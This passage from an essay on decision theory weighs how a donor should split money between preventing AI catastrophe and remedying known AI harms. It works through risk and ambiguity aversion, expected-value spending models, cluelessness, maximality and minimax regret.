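1. Under expected value, the long happy future contributes 10¹⁴ units and the miserable one takes away 10¹².
2. Squaring cuts the weight on the happy future from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰, so it contributes only 10⁹ units.
3. The weight on the miserable future roughly doubles, from 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷, so it takes away 2 × 10¹² units.
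4. Hastening extinction shrinks both futures in the same proportion. Since the misery now counts 2,000 times as much as the happiness, this is an improvement, worth about 18 million units after subtracting the mediocre futures that are also lost.

Pettigrew doesn't recommend extinction. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with adding up happiness and suffering in this way, and he is agnostic about that. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, argue that their case for giving priority to the far future holds under plausible forms of risk aversion.

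Buchak gives one reason to use such a cautious rule. She argues that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, such as future generations, we should presume they are as risk-avoidant as a reasonable person can be. She uses this to defend costly action on climate change, whereas Pettigrew uses a similar principle to cast doubt on the value of human survival. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, replies that respecting people's attitudes means evaluating the gamble each person faces and then combining the results, whereas Pettigrew applies a risk-averse rule to the total for everyone. Evaluating each person's gamble doesn't work when the choice affects who will exist, because someone who exists in only some outcomes doesn't face a gamble we could evaluate for her.

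Pettigrew's result is about risk, not ambiguity, because every future in Pettigrew's model has an exact probability. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* treats ambiguity aversion and risk avoidance as separate reasons to focus on the worst case, and the result relies only on risk avoidance. With a single prior, maxmin, α-maxmin and the smooth model all lead to the same choice as expected value, so a donor who was averse only to ambiguity would pay to prevent extinction.

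Ambiguity aversion could still lead to Pettigrew's conclusion, but only if some prior in the donor's set made the long miserable future more likely than the long happy one. That would mean raising the miserable future's probability about a hundredfold from Pettigrew's figure. Maxmin over total value would then rank the options using only that kind of prior and favour extinction. A donor who takes such a future seriously has the less drastic option of funding work that makes misery less likely if humanity survives, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize permanent control.

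## The view that aversion to ambiguity should play no part

Some decision theorists would tell the donor to ignore her dislike of unknown probabilities, form the best single estimate she can, and fund whatever has the highest expected value. Not knowing a probability doesn't in itself harm anyone. People who die in a catastrophe are no worse off because forecasters disagreed about its probability, and a wrongful arrest is no easier to bear because there are good statistics on how often such arrests happen.

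On this view, both kinds of ambiguity-averse donor make the mistake of letting ambiguity aversion affect their choice, which leads one to spend too little on preventing catastrophe and the other too much. When the donor in the budget example applied maxmin to the difference she made, she chose 15 units of known-harms work over a catastrophe programme worth 20 units at the midpoint. When she applied it to total value, she gave up 25 units of known-harms work to fund the same programme. In both cases she lost 5 units of expected good, and nobody else gained anything in return.

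### Plans that change when information arrives

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that ambiguity aversion is a mistake rather than a matter of taste. They take their test of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler, who defend the aversion. Under this test, a choice is rational if the person doesn't regret it after being taken through an analysis of it. Many of Ellsberg's respondents seem to pass, since they kept their choices even after seeing that those choices violated the sure-thing principle. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think these respondents would be embarrassed if they saw what happens when information arrives in stages. They work through several examples in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), an earlier version of the paper, including one that applies to the urn with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones.

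Suppose Anna wins $100 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, someone tells her so, and she then wins $100 if she correctly guesses whether it is red or black. She follows maxmin and considers every mix of black and yellow possible.

1. Before the draw, she compares two plans. Guessing black wins on black or yellow, which has a known chance of 2/3, so it is worth $67. Guessing red wins on red or yellow, which is worth $33 in the worst case. She plans to guess black.
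2. She hears that the ball isn't yellow. If the urn contains no black balls, the ball must be red. If it contains 60, the chance of black is 60 in 90. So black now has a probability between 0 and 2/3, and red between 1/3 and 1.
3. In the worst case, guessing black is now worth $0 and guessing red is worth $33. She guesses red.

Anna ends up with the bet she valued at $33 instead of the one she valued at $67. Other rules that produce the popular answers lead to the same problem. Once Anna learns that the ball is not yellow, what yellow would have paid no longer matters, so her preference between red and black should be the same whether that prize was $100 or nothing. But before the draw she prefers black if yellow pays $100 and red if it pays nothing, so whichever colour she prefers afterwards, she abandons one of the two plans.

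If Anna doesn't foresee this, she can lose money for certain. Given a choice between the bet on red or yellow for free and the two-stage game for $1, she pays the dollar because she intends to guess black. She then guesses red and ends up a dollar poorer than if she had taken the free bet, whatever the colour of the ball. If she does foresee it, she will pay up to $33 to fix her guess in advance and not hear whether the ball is yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this especially odd in someone whose complaint was a lack of reliable information.

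Anna could also resolve to stick to her plan. But suppose she has to buy the prize on yellow before the draw. At a price of $30 she buys it and later guesses black, whereas at $40 she doesn't buy it and later guesses red. By the time she guesses, she knows the ball isn't yellow and any money she spent is gone, so a sunk cost has determined her guess. The economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed that people in this position should update their beliefs in whatever way keeps them to the plan. On hearing that the ball isn't yellow, Anna would then have to rule out urns with fewer than 15 black balls, but only if she had bought the prize. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that beliefs should change only in response to facts.

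People who hold this view explain the popular answers to the urn problem as a sensible habit applied in the wrong setting. In ordinary life, anyone who offers a bet or a used car probably knows something the buyer doesn't, so it is wise to avoid unfamiliar odds. In a laboratory urn experiment, there is no better-informed opponent. Caution about AI can still be reasonable, on this account, wherever a better-informed company has an interest in what the donor decides.

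### Replies to the charge of irrationality

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, answer that consistency is only part of rationality. A person who starts out certain that smoking is harmless can ignore all the evidence and still satisfy all of Savage's axioms. Gilboa and colleagues also want beliefs to have a justification, and sometimes nobody has one. Their example is an official who must decide whether to give newborn babies a vaccine that will prevent some deaths and may cause others, when the probabilities are unknown. Some babies will probably die whatever the official decides. Gilboa and colleagues deny that it would be rational to pick a probability arbitrarily, act on it, and then face the bereaved parents.

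They admit that maxmin breaks the sure-thing principle, which "appears eminently rational", and they suspect that some situations have no perfectly rational choice. But they think the principle is more convincing for some problems than others. With the three-colour urn, the principle refers to the ball being yellow, which anyone can check. With Ellsberg's two urns, it has to refer to an event such as "one urn would give a black ball and the other a red one", which a person who draws from only one urn can never check. A president who goes to war likewise never learns what peace would have brought. The donor is in much the same position, because she will never see the world in which she funded the other programme.

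This is a good reply to the demand for a precise probability, but it doesn't help Anna with her change of plan with the three-colour urn. In *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein conceded that Bayesian methods (which start from a single probability assignment and update it on evidence) do not explain what makes beliefs reasonable. Their advice to use your best estimate is therefore not much help in the case of AI, where a donor may be unable to decide whether to start from the sceptics' 0.12% or the concerned group's 20%.

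Bradley and Stefánsson address the change of plan in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*. They suggest that people can reasonably care about chances as well as outcomes, and that a 50% chance of a good may be worth more than half as much as the good. This would explain why tossing a coin for a prize that two people deserve equally seems better than handing it to one of them. It would also explain the preference for a known 50% chance over a chance that could be anything from 0 to 100%.

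If so, Anna has a reason to change her mind. Before the draw, guessing black gave her a known chance of 2/3. Once she learns that the ball isn't yellow, that chance is unknown, so the plan has lost the feature she liked. A sensible person anticipates this and never pays a dollar for nothing. Bradley and Stefánsson reject the assumption that a plan carried out in stages must be worth the same as a single bet with the same payoffs.

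They accept that such a person will sometimes avoid free information, and compare her to someone who wants a coin toss to settle fairly who gets a prize, and so shouldn't look at the coin before deciding which side stands for whom. The comparison is persuasive where the information couldn't have improved the decision, but it would be a poor excuse for a donor who refused to read a free study of AI risk. In the budget example, she wouldn't have to refuse a study that revealed the exact probability of catastrophe, because she could then choose the better programme whatever the figure was. In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's urn example, only information that settles part of the question causes the problem, but most real research provides information of that kind.

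Bradley and Stefánsson's defence also depends on chances being valuable in themselves. That is plausible when two people each want a prize, but less so when a donor only wants the world to go well. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees that nobody has justified the Ellsberg choices, but argues that rational people facing ambiguity should look for robust options instead of trying to avoid ambiguity.

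The critics have shown that ambiguity aversion has drawbacks, and the defenders have shown that insisting on a single probability does too. Even a completely successful defence would show only that the aversion is permissible, and would give donors who lack it no reason to acquire it.

### Whose attitude a public body should adopt

A private donor may perhaps act on her own feelings about unknown probabilities, but a government spends other people's money on dangers that other people face. *Egalitarianism under severe uncertainty* (2018), by Thomas Rowe and Alex Voorhoeve, begins with the British government's response to a new strain of H1N1 influenza in 2009. The government could buy enough antiviral drugs and vaccine for the whole population for £1.2 billion, about 1% of that year's health budget, or a limited supply for much less. Rowe and Voorhoeve hold that decision-makers may pay something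 to avoid severe uncertainty, and they combine this with a concern for equality. But if decision-makers may pay, somebody's attitude to uncertainty has to determine how much. Jabarian (2020), in *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion*, objects to Rowe and Voorhoeve's view with a two-stage version of Ellsberg's experiment.

One answer is that the government should defer to the attitudes of the people affected. Buchak's presumption that other people are cautious applies only when we don't know their attitudes to risk. If you are choosing between a safer and a riskier medical treatment for a stranger, and you know which risks the stranger would accept, you should defer to that. Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, treats ambiguity aversion as a reasonable form of risk aversion, so the same presumption of caution covers unknown probabilities. Stefánsson uses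 this to work out which distributions of welfare are fair, but it also applies to public safety. Citizens who dislike ambiguity about whether they will survive have little reason to care how much of the credit for their survival belongs to a particular agency. Deferring to them would therefore tend to favour guarding against catastrophe.

However, deferring to people's preferences can conflict with impartiality. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients who need it equally. It can choose between them with a fair coin or with a draw from Ellsberg's unknown urn. Either way, exactly one patient gets the drug, so an impartial hospital that judges by results alone should think the two methods equally good. But if the patients are ambiguity-averse, both would prefer the coin. The hospital can't both follow their unanimous preference and judge by results alone.

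Bradley (2022), in *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity*, proves a much more general result. Suppose an evaluator treats people impartially, counts a policy as at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every state of the world, and gives some weak consideration to what is good for each individual. An evaluator who meets these modest conditions must be neutral towards uncertainty about well-being. According to Bradley, we must therefore either accept neutrality or give up one of the conditions.

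An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would not divide people into winners and losers as the hospital's choice does, so cautious citizens and a cautious government could agree about it. But by Bradley's result, that government would still have to violate one of the conditions in some case. Al-Najjar and Weinstein would presumably tell it to be neutral toward ambiguity from the start. The vaccine example suggests a different requirement, that officials should be able to justify their choice to the people who bear the consequences. A neutral official who relies on an invented probability also fails to meet that requirement.

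### How much expected value recommends spending

Even if the donor is persuaded to drop her aversion to ambiguity, she still doesn't know which programme to fund, because people who maximise expected value disagree about AI as widely as anyone else.

A strong argument for spending a lot comes from Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from Covid-19. The disease threatened to kill about 0.3% of people, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response. In Jones's model, a person divides an income y between consumption c and spending x on safety, and maximises

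u(c) + (1 − δ(x))·β·V

where u(c) is the value of consuming now, δ(x) is the probability of extinction, V is the value of the life that follows and β discounts the future. More spending lowers δ(x), but with diminishing returns. In the basic version the danger comes once, after ten years, and future generations count for nothing. The main assumptions give a rough answer:

1. American agencies value an average life at about $10 million, or 180 years of consumption. After ten years have passed and with some discounting, this falls to about 120.
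2. The probability of extinction is 1% without any spending, and spending can remove at most half of it. Removing that half is worth 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6 of a year's income.
3. Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The correction for this limited effectiveness is 1/(0.5 × 10) = 0.2.
4. The best share of GDP to spend each year is about 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

An answer of 40% is too large for the approximation to be reliable. The exact solution is 15.8%, and it changes as follows when Jones alters one assumption at a time:

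| Assumption | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Basic version | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including an extinction risk between 0 and 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on catastrophic risks, without appealing to the distant future.

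But in 33.1% of Jones's simulations the best amount to spend was zero. This happens when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. With the other basic assumptions unchanged, a risk of 0.1% is low enough to make zero the best amount. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI-caused extinction a median probability of 0.03% by 2050, so someone who trusted them would spend nothing in this model. The average of 8.1% isn't quite a recommendation, because it averages the best amounts for people who each know their own assumptions to be true, whereas a government has to choose one budget without knowing which assumptions are true.

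In the model, Jones also compares safety spending only with private consumption. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar spent on safety in the basic version yields roughly three dollars' worth of benefit. That beats consumption, but a programme against wrongful arrests that yielded five dollars' worth of benefit per dollar would be a better use of the money. Jones therefore makes a good case that societies should spend more on AI safety than they do, but does not show that it should come before work on known harms.

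### Uncertainty about the size of the tail

Ambiguity can make a person more cautious even if she has no aversion to it. Suppose that scientists expect 3°C of warming, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1°C. The chance of more than 6°C is then 0.13%. If the standard deviation is instead equally likely to be 0.5°C or 1.5°C, its average is still 1°C, but the chance of more than 6°C rises to 1.1%, about eight times as high. Nearly all of that chance comes from the case where the standard deviation is 1.5°C.

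*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), by the economist Martin Weitzman, takes this to its limit in a result called the dismal theorem. Y stands for the logarithm of future consumption, so a very negative Y means near-total ruin.

1. If Y has a normal distribution with an unknown spread, averaging over the possible spreads gives a distribution with a fat tail. The probability of ruin shrinks only like a power of the distance from the centre.
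2. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to poorer people. Its value is proportional to e^(−ηY), where η measures risk aversion, so it grows exponentially as Y falls.
3. The exponential growth outpaces the shrinking probability, and the expected value of an extra unit in the future is infinite.

Someone who maximised expected utility would then give up almost everything today to guarantee a little consumption later. The theorem relies on ordinary risk aversion and unlimited losses, not on ambiguity aversion. Weitzman recognised that the answer becomes finite if the worst possible loss is bounded, although it may then depend heavily on where the bound lies.

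The theorem doesn't apply directly to the budget example, in which a catastrophe does a fixed amount of harm. But something similar happens when the donor is unsure of the order of magnitude of the catastrophe's probability. If 0.1%, 1% and 10% seem equally likely to her, the average is 3.7%, well above the middle value of 1%. The catastrophe programme is then worth 7.4 units, compared with 2 units if the probability is 1%.

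### Why speculative dangers tend to look worst

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel noticed that people who study existential risks worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* offers an explanation. A reasonable person first hearing about overpopulation in the 1960s, or about misaligned AI more recently, might give it a 10% chance of being a major threat to human survival. There is then about a 90% chance that a thorough investigation would make her less worried. Climate scientists have the evidence for such an investigation, but researchers on misaligned AI have had to rely much more on abstract arguments and loose analogies, so her estimate stays near 10%.

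Garfinkel doesn't conclude from this that we should discount the danger from AI. Suppose there are two slot machines, each with a 10% chance of being the kind that pays. You look up the model number of the first and find that it almost certainly doesn't pay. The second has no markings. The second machine is the better bet, even though it probably doesn't pay either. Similarly, people may be right to worry more about AI than about better-understood dangers, while expecting that they will probably look too worried in hindsight.

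A commenter doubted the starting figure of 10%. If 99% of the dangers that provoke a first reaction of "maybe this could be huge" turn out to deserve a probability of 1%, and the rest are certain, the initial probability should be 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100%, or about 2%. Garfinkel replied that the 10% applied only to the most plausible candidates. With the commenter's 2%, the catastrophe programme is worth 4 units instead of 20.

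A related statistical argument does count against speculative programmes. A very noisy estimate is more likely to be high by luck, so the donor should move it further towards what is typical of similar programmes. Suppose programmes of this cost do 10 units of good on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and that both the true values and the errors are normally distributed. The corrected estimate is

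10 + w·(raw estimate − 10), where w = 5²/(5² + error²)

and "error" is the standard deviation of the error in the raw estimate.

| Programme | Raw estimate | Error | w | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-harms programme | 15 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 14 |
| Catastrophe programme | 20 | 10 | 0.2 | 12 |

The donor now funds the known-harms programme because she is maximising expected value with better estimates, though her choice looks like ambiguity aversion. The correction can also favour speculative programmes, since it would raise a raw estimate of 2 units for the catastrophe programme to 8.4. She should apply it only to a raw estimate, because if her 20 units already account for how often such estimates turn out too high, shrinking them again would count the same doubt twice.

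The result depends on which programmes she regards as similar. Past efforts to prevent nuclear war or pandemics may have varied far more in value than a standard deviation of 5 implies. If she uses a standard deviation of 20 and keeps the average at 10, the corrected estimate is 18 units for the catastrophe programme and 14.9 for the known-harms programme, so the catastrophe programme again ranks first.

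## The view that the choice is open or the budget should be divided

When reasonable assumptions lead to opposite choices, as they can in the budget example, some philosophers conclude that neither programme is better and that the donor may fund either. Others, mostly economists, would divide the money to limit the harm if any one assumption is wrong.

### Maximality and E-admissibility

Maxmin, α-maxmin and the smooth model give every option a single number, so they can rank any two options. Other rules keep the set of priors but leave some options unranked. Under *maximality*, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every prior in the set, and a person may choose any option that no alternative beats in this way. Under *E-admissibility*, she may choose an option only if at least one prior in the set gives it the highest expected value.

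When there are only two options, the rules agree. The catastrophe programme is worth 2 units if the probability of catastrophe, p, is 1%, and 38 units if it is 19%. If k = 15, the catastrophe programme does more good than the known-harms programme when p is above 7.5% and less when p is below that. Neither programme is better under every prior, so the donor may fund either, and the same is true for any k between 2 and 38. Both rules compare options under one prior at a time, so what would have happened without her money cancels out, and she gets the same answer whether she counts total value or the difference she makes.

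With three options, E-admissibility and maximality can disagree. Suppose a programme to speed up medical uses of AI does 40 units of good for certain, but also hastens AI development and so raises p by 2% of its value. The programme's net worth is 38 units if p is 1% and 2 units if p is 19%. Suppose also that k = 15 and the donor must give everything to one programme. Whatever p is, either the medical programme or the catastrophe programme is worth at least 20 units, so E-admissibility excludes the known-harms programme. Maximality allows it, because neither of the other programmes beats it under every prior.

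In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) counts it against maximality that the rule can allow a choice that no reasonable prior recommends. But E-admissibility has faults too. For example, it seems to leave no room for the ambiguity aversion in the popular answers to the three-colour urn, because no single prior makes both answers better than their alternatives. Mogensen claims only that maximality is plausible enough that we should avoid conclusions that conflict with it.

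### Small improvements

Two unranked programmes are not equally good. If they were, adding one unit to either would make it better than the other. But if k rises from 15 to 16, the catastrophe programme still does more good under some priors and less under others, so the donor may still fund either. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening. The donor may still fund either even if k rises to 25, although she would choose 25 units over 15 if those were her options.

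Maximality can cause trouble when choices come one after another. Suppose the donor has promised her money to a known-harms programme with k = 25. Maximality permits her to switch to the catastrophe programme, and later to switch again to a known-harms programme with k = 15. She would then be certain to do 10 units less good than if she had never switched. Mogensen discusses a similar case by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a person may turn down two bets that together guarantee a gain of $5. A defender of maximality who calls such a person irrational has to deny that a series of rational choices is always rational as a whole.

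Maximality also gives extreme priors a lot of influence. If k = 3, the catastrophe programme does more good whenever p is above 1.5%, but the donor may still fund work on known harms because her set includes values as low as 1%. *A note against the maximality rule*, an entry in a 2026 essay competition, illustrates this objection with an AI example. Someone who puts the chance that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk between 45% and 65% may support the pause, oppose it or ignore it. She would have the same options if she thought the odds were exactly even, so her evidence in favour of a pause makes no difference to what she may do.

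*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, from the same competition, suggests that one option can be better than another to a greater or lesser degree. A simple version compares the midpoints of the two ranges. Suppose k = 1.9 and the donor lowers the smallest probability in her set from 1% to 0.9%. Under maximality, she had to fund the catastrophe programme before the change but can fund either programme after it, even though the midpoint of the catastrophe programme's value falls only from 20 units to 19.9. One of the competition's judges objected that adding the same background consequences to both options can reverse the result of comparing midpoints. This can also happen under maxmin.

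### Mogensen's argument for cluelessness

Mogensen uses maximality to reach a much more disturbing conclusion, starting from two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a seriously ill child. The Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for about $4,500, according to GiveWell's estimates at the time. A donor who wants to do the most good apparently ought to choose the malaria charity, but Mogensen argues that she may choose either:

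1. Almost all of the difference in value between the two gifts comes from their effects over centuries or longer.
2. Nobody can predict these effects. Saving children might make the population larger, or smaller if parents respond by having fewer children. A larger population might damage the environment or produce more inventions, and either could slightly change the chance of human extinction.
3. With evidence this poor, the donor should use a set of priors, and some priors in it will favour granting wishes.
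4. By maximality, neither gift is better than the other.

Mogensen can't prove that the set has to be so wide, and relies largely on intuition. The argument also applies to work on AI. Mogensen says that we have no good evidence that attempts to prevent extinction, including warnings about AI, achieve their ultimate aims, and that we are unlikely to get any. In the budget example, some priors might imply that the catastrophe programme raises p by 2% of its value instead of lowering it. The programme would then be worth anything from −38 to 38 units, and under maximality it would not rank above doing nothing.

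The argument also applies to the known-harms programme. The k units are its direct benefit, but a ban on face recognition might also affect which companies lead in AI or how much people trust their governments, with consequences that nobody can trace. Mogensen still suspects that the usual priorities of effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do the most good) are right, but it is hard to find a decision theory that supports those priorities without understating how little we know about the distant future.

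### Whether reasonable priors vary so much

Greaves and MacAskill reply that reasonable priors don't disagree enough to cause this problem. They describe what someone would have to believe for AI safety spending to do less good than malaria nets:

- there will be only 10¹⁴ people in the future, on average;
- the probability of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%;
- $1 billion of careful spending would remove only 0.001% of that probability.

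Multiplying these gives 10,000 lives saved for $1 billion, or 0.001 lives per $100, whereas nets save about 0.025 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill think no reasonable set of priors includes this combination. They admit that this is less clear than the claim that nobody should adopt the combination as a single best estimate.

If the stakes are as large as they believe, maximality can settle the choice. In the budget example, if the loss were ten times as great, the catastrophe programme would be worth at least 20 units under every prior, so a donor with k = 15 would have to fund it.

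The reply is fairly convincing about the size of the danger. Even the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a median probability of 0.38%, hundreds of times the figure on the list. The reply is less convincing about whether safety work helps at all. Greaves and MacAskill say it would be too pessimistic to think such work at least as likely to backfire as to succeed. That is a good answer for a donor with a single prior, but under maximality the choice stays open if even one reasonable prior implies that the work does more harm than good. Safety research might help companies release more powerful systems sooner, or make the companies overconfident. A prior that gives these effects a lot of weight may be wrong, but it doesn't seem absurd.

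### Possibilities nobody has thought of

A set of priors covers only the possibilities that people have thought of. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the distant future. They might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, without any idea of how much science would matter. Greaves and MacAskill think a donor can allow for unforeseen possibilities with a catch-all state. Thinking of more possibilities might change her estimates, but it is still rational to act on the ones she has now.

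The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni thinks this kind of unawareness is a much bigger problem. According to *Cluelessness*, a summary of his argument, we understand the possible consequences of any two actions too coarsely to compare their expected values, so nobody is justified in preferring one action to another on the basis of all its consequences for everyone. A catch-all state doesn't obviously help, because the donor has to give it a value under each option, and she has little basis for choosing one if she can't imagine what the state contains. In *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, Tremlett and Aldred (2026) offered up to $50,000 for a truly exceptional reply to the argument.

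*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, one of the replies, recommends building people's capacity to act well later, partly because they can use it on considerations nobody has thought of yet. DiGiovanni answered that building capacity also has large side effects, which we understand no better. The disagreement is partly about how much evidence a comparison needs. Under maximality, large and obscure side effects can easily leave two strategies unranked, but on a theory with degrees of justification they may only weaken the case for one of them.

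Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, suggest setting aside the consequences we are clueless about and deciding on the basis of the rest. They admit that their method can rank options in a circle, and they think it favours helping people in the near term over trying to improve the far future. A commenter on a forum post about the theory, also titled *Bracketing cluelessness*, pointed out that many people who worry about AI expect it may kill the recipients of malaria nets fairly soon. Setting aside the far future would not remove such a catastrophe from the comparison. The method would favour known harms only if the donor were also clueless about whether safety work protects people alive today.

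DiGiovanni's conclusion is only about impartial reasons that take every consequence into account. A donor who accepts it could still think she owes something to people wrongly arrested because of faulty software, and fund the known-harms programme for that reason.

### Minimax regret

If k is between 2 and 38, maximality permits the donor to divide the budget in any way or give it all to one programme. A donor who wants a definite division needs another rule. The best known is *minimax regret*, which Savage proposed in 1951 and Rennels and colleagues applied to climate policy. A division's regret under a given prior is how far its expected value falls below that of the best option. The donor then chooses the division whose largest regret under any of the priors is smallest.

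Suppose the programmes have constant returns, so that half the money does half the good, and let s be the share that goes to the catastrophe programme:

1. If p is 19%, the best choice is to give everything to the catastrophe programme. The money that went to known harms causes a regret of (1 − s)(38 − k).
2. If p is 1%, the best choice is to give everything to the known-harms programme. The money that went to the catastrophe programme causes a regret of s(k − 2).
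3. For values of p in between, the regret is never larger than both of these, so the donor can ignore them.
4. Raising s lowers the regret at 19% and increases the regret at 1%. The larger of the two is therefore smallest when they are equal, which happens when s = (38 − k)/36.

The catastrophe programme gets 64% of the money if k = 15 and 36% if k = 25.

| Division of the budget | Largest regret if k = 15 | Largest regret if k = 25 |
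|---|---|---|
| All to the catastrophe programme | 13 | 23 |
| All to the known-harms programme | 23 | 13 |
| Minimax-regret division | 8.3 | 8.3 |

Constant returns are a reasonable assumption for one donor's gift. But a government with a huge budget would eventually run out of good projects of either kind, so it would have reason to fund both even if it knew every probability.

Under constant returns, expected value and maxmin never recommend a division unless the two programmes are exactly tied. Under maxmin, the same probability is the worst case however the budget is divided, so all the money goes to the catastrophe programme if the donor judges total value, and to known harms if she judges the difference made. Minimax regret can recommend a division because it uses both ends of the probability range, which also makes it less sensitive to a single estimate. With k = 15, raising the highest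 probability from 19% to 30% increases the catastrophe programme's share only from 64% to 78%. If the donor's range instead ran from the sceptical group's 0.12% to the concerned group's 20%, the share would be 63%.

One weakness of the rule is that adding an option the donor would barely fund can completely change her choice. Suppose k = 15 and somebody proposes a reckless programme worth 50 units if p is 1% and −100,000 units if p is 19%. She would give it about 0.01% of her budget. But because it would be the best choice if p is 1%, funding the catastrophe programme becomes much more regrettable in that case. That programme's share drops from 64% to nothing, and almost all the money goes to known harms. The donor would need a principled reason to leave such proposals off her list.

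### Manski on diversified policy

The economist Charles Manski has developed the case for dividing public policies in this way. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, considers a planner who must choose between a familiar treatment with a known benefit, W, and a new one whose benefit lies somewhere between L and U. Under minimax regret, the share of people who should get the new treatment is

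(U − W)/(U − L).

This gives the donor's formula when W is k, L is 2 and U is 38.

Manski illustrates the idea with an imaginary disease, x-pox, that infects everyone and kills anyone who goes without effective treatment. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If a health agency gives everyone the same treatment, either everyone lives or everyone dies. If it gives each treatment to half the population, exactly half survive. Manski thinks people can reasonably argue for either policy. But if a second wave of infection will follow, dividing the population has another advantage, because the first wave will show which treatment works.

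The division should then change as evidence arrives. In one of Manski's examples, a school district doesn't know whether a summer course will help its pupils complete more years of high school. It begins by enrolling 32.5% of them. As the early groups do better than other pupils, it raises the share to 40%, 50%, 70% and finally 100%.

A donor could revise her division in the same way. If she learned that p is at least 5%, the catastrophe programme would be worth at least 10 units, and its share at k = 15 would rise from 64% to 82%. But she would learn less from her own spending than the school district learns from the summer course, because the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that the money helped.

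Manski also warns that some policies can't be diversified. A government could tax carbon emissions from only half of its companies, but everyone would still live in the same climate. Likewise, pausing half of the world's AI laboratories would not protect half of the world's people, although a donor can divide a budget between AI programmes. *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (Manski 2025) discusses whether a society might prefer to treat everyone equally.

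### When ambiguity aversion favours dividing a gift

Minimax regret recommends dividing the budget even between unrelated programmes. Buchak shows that ambiguity aversion under the α-maxmin rule recommends division in fewer cases. Suppose a donor has $200 for two charities. Each $100 given to a charity does 2 units of good if its approach works and 1 unit if it doesn't. For each charity, the probability that the approach works could be 25% or 75%.

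1. Giving $200 to one charity is worth 2.5 units at worst and 3.5 at best. A donor who puts a weight of 0.75 on the worst case values this at 2.75 units.
2. Suppose the probability is always 75% for one charity when it is 25% for the other. Giving $100 to each is then worth exactly 3 units, so she divides the money.
3. If the probability could instead be 25% for both charities at once, or 75% for both, dividing the money is again worth between 2.5 and 3.5 units. She gains nothing by it.

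In Buchak's terms, the probabilities have to constrain each other. This can happen when the charities rely on opposing scientific models, so that evidence for one counts against the other. The catastrophe programme and the medical AI programme are linked because one is worth most when p is high and the other when p is low. Splitting the budget equally between them does 20 units of good whatever p is. A donor who applied maxmin to the difference she made would value either programme alone at only 2 units but the combination at 20, so she would choose the combination over a known-harms programme with k = 15.

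A known-harms programme can't provide this protection if it does exactly k units of good whatever p is, but its benefit may actually depend on how AI develops. If AI remains a controllable tool, biased software may stay in use for decades and rules against it will keep doing good, whereas those rules may soon stop mattering if AI escapes human control. Suppose the known-harms programme does 25 units of good when p is 1%, falling steadily to 5 units when p is 19%. Its worst case is then 5 units, compared with 2 for the catastrophe programme. Putting 36% of the budget into the catastrophe programme and the rest into known harms does about 16.8 units of good under every prior.

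The two programmes could also do the most good in the same circumstances. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan trace the greatest danger to the people who control AI, and careless, powerful companies could make both present harms and a catastrophe worse. If so, dividing the money would protect the donor much less. Nobody has measured whether this tendency is stronger than the opposite one, so it is unclear whether Buchak's condition holds for AI harms and AI catastrophe.

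The condition also depends on the α-maxmin rule, under which the penalty for ambiguity grows in proportion to the money at stake. In the smooth model, the penalty grows faster than the stake, so it is very small when the stake in an ambiguous programme is small. If the donor applies that model to the difference she makes, with k = 15 and an aversion of λ = 0.05, she gives about 32% of her budget to the catastrophe programme even though the benefit of the known-harms programme is certain.

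Buchak first assumes that the only ambiguity in the world is about the charities' own effects. If there is other ambiguity, an ambiguity-averse donor may prefer to give everything to a charity that reduces it. The catastrophe programme is such a charity for a donor who applies maxmin to total value.

How a donor should divide her money also depends on what others spend. Buchak points out that if many others already support one charity, an ambiguity-averse donor who cares about the overall result may do best to give everything to the other. The same is true for a donor who follows minimax regret. Suppose other donors spend $90 million on known harms and $10 million on preventing catastrophe, while the best division of the total is 36% for known harms and 64% for preventing catastrophe. A donor with $1 million should then give all of it to preventing catastrophe. If the others' amounts were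 reversed, she should give it all to known harms.

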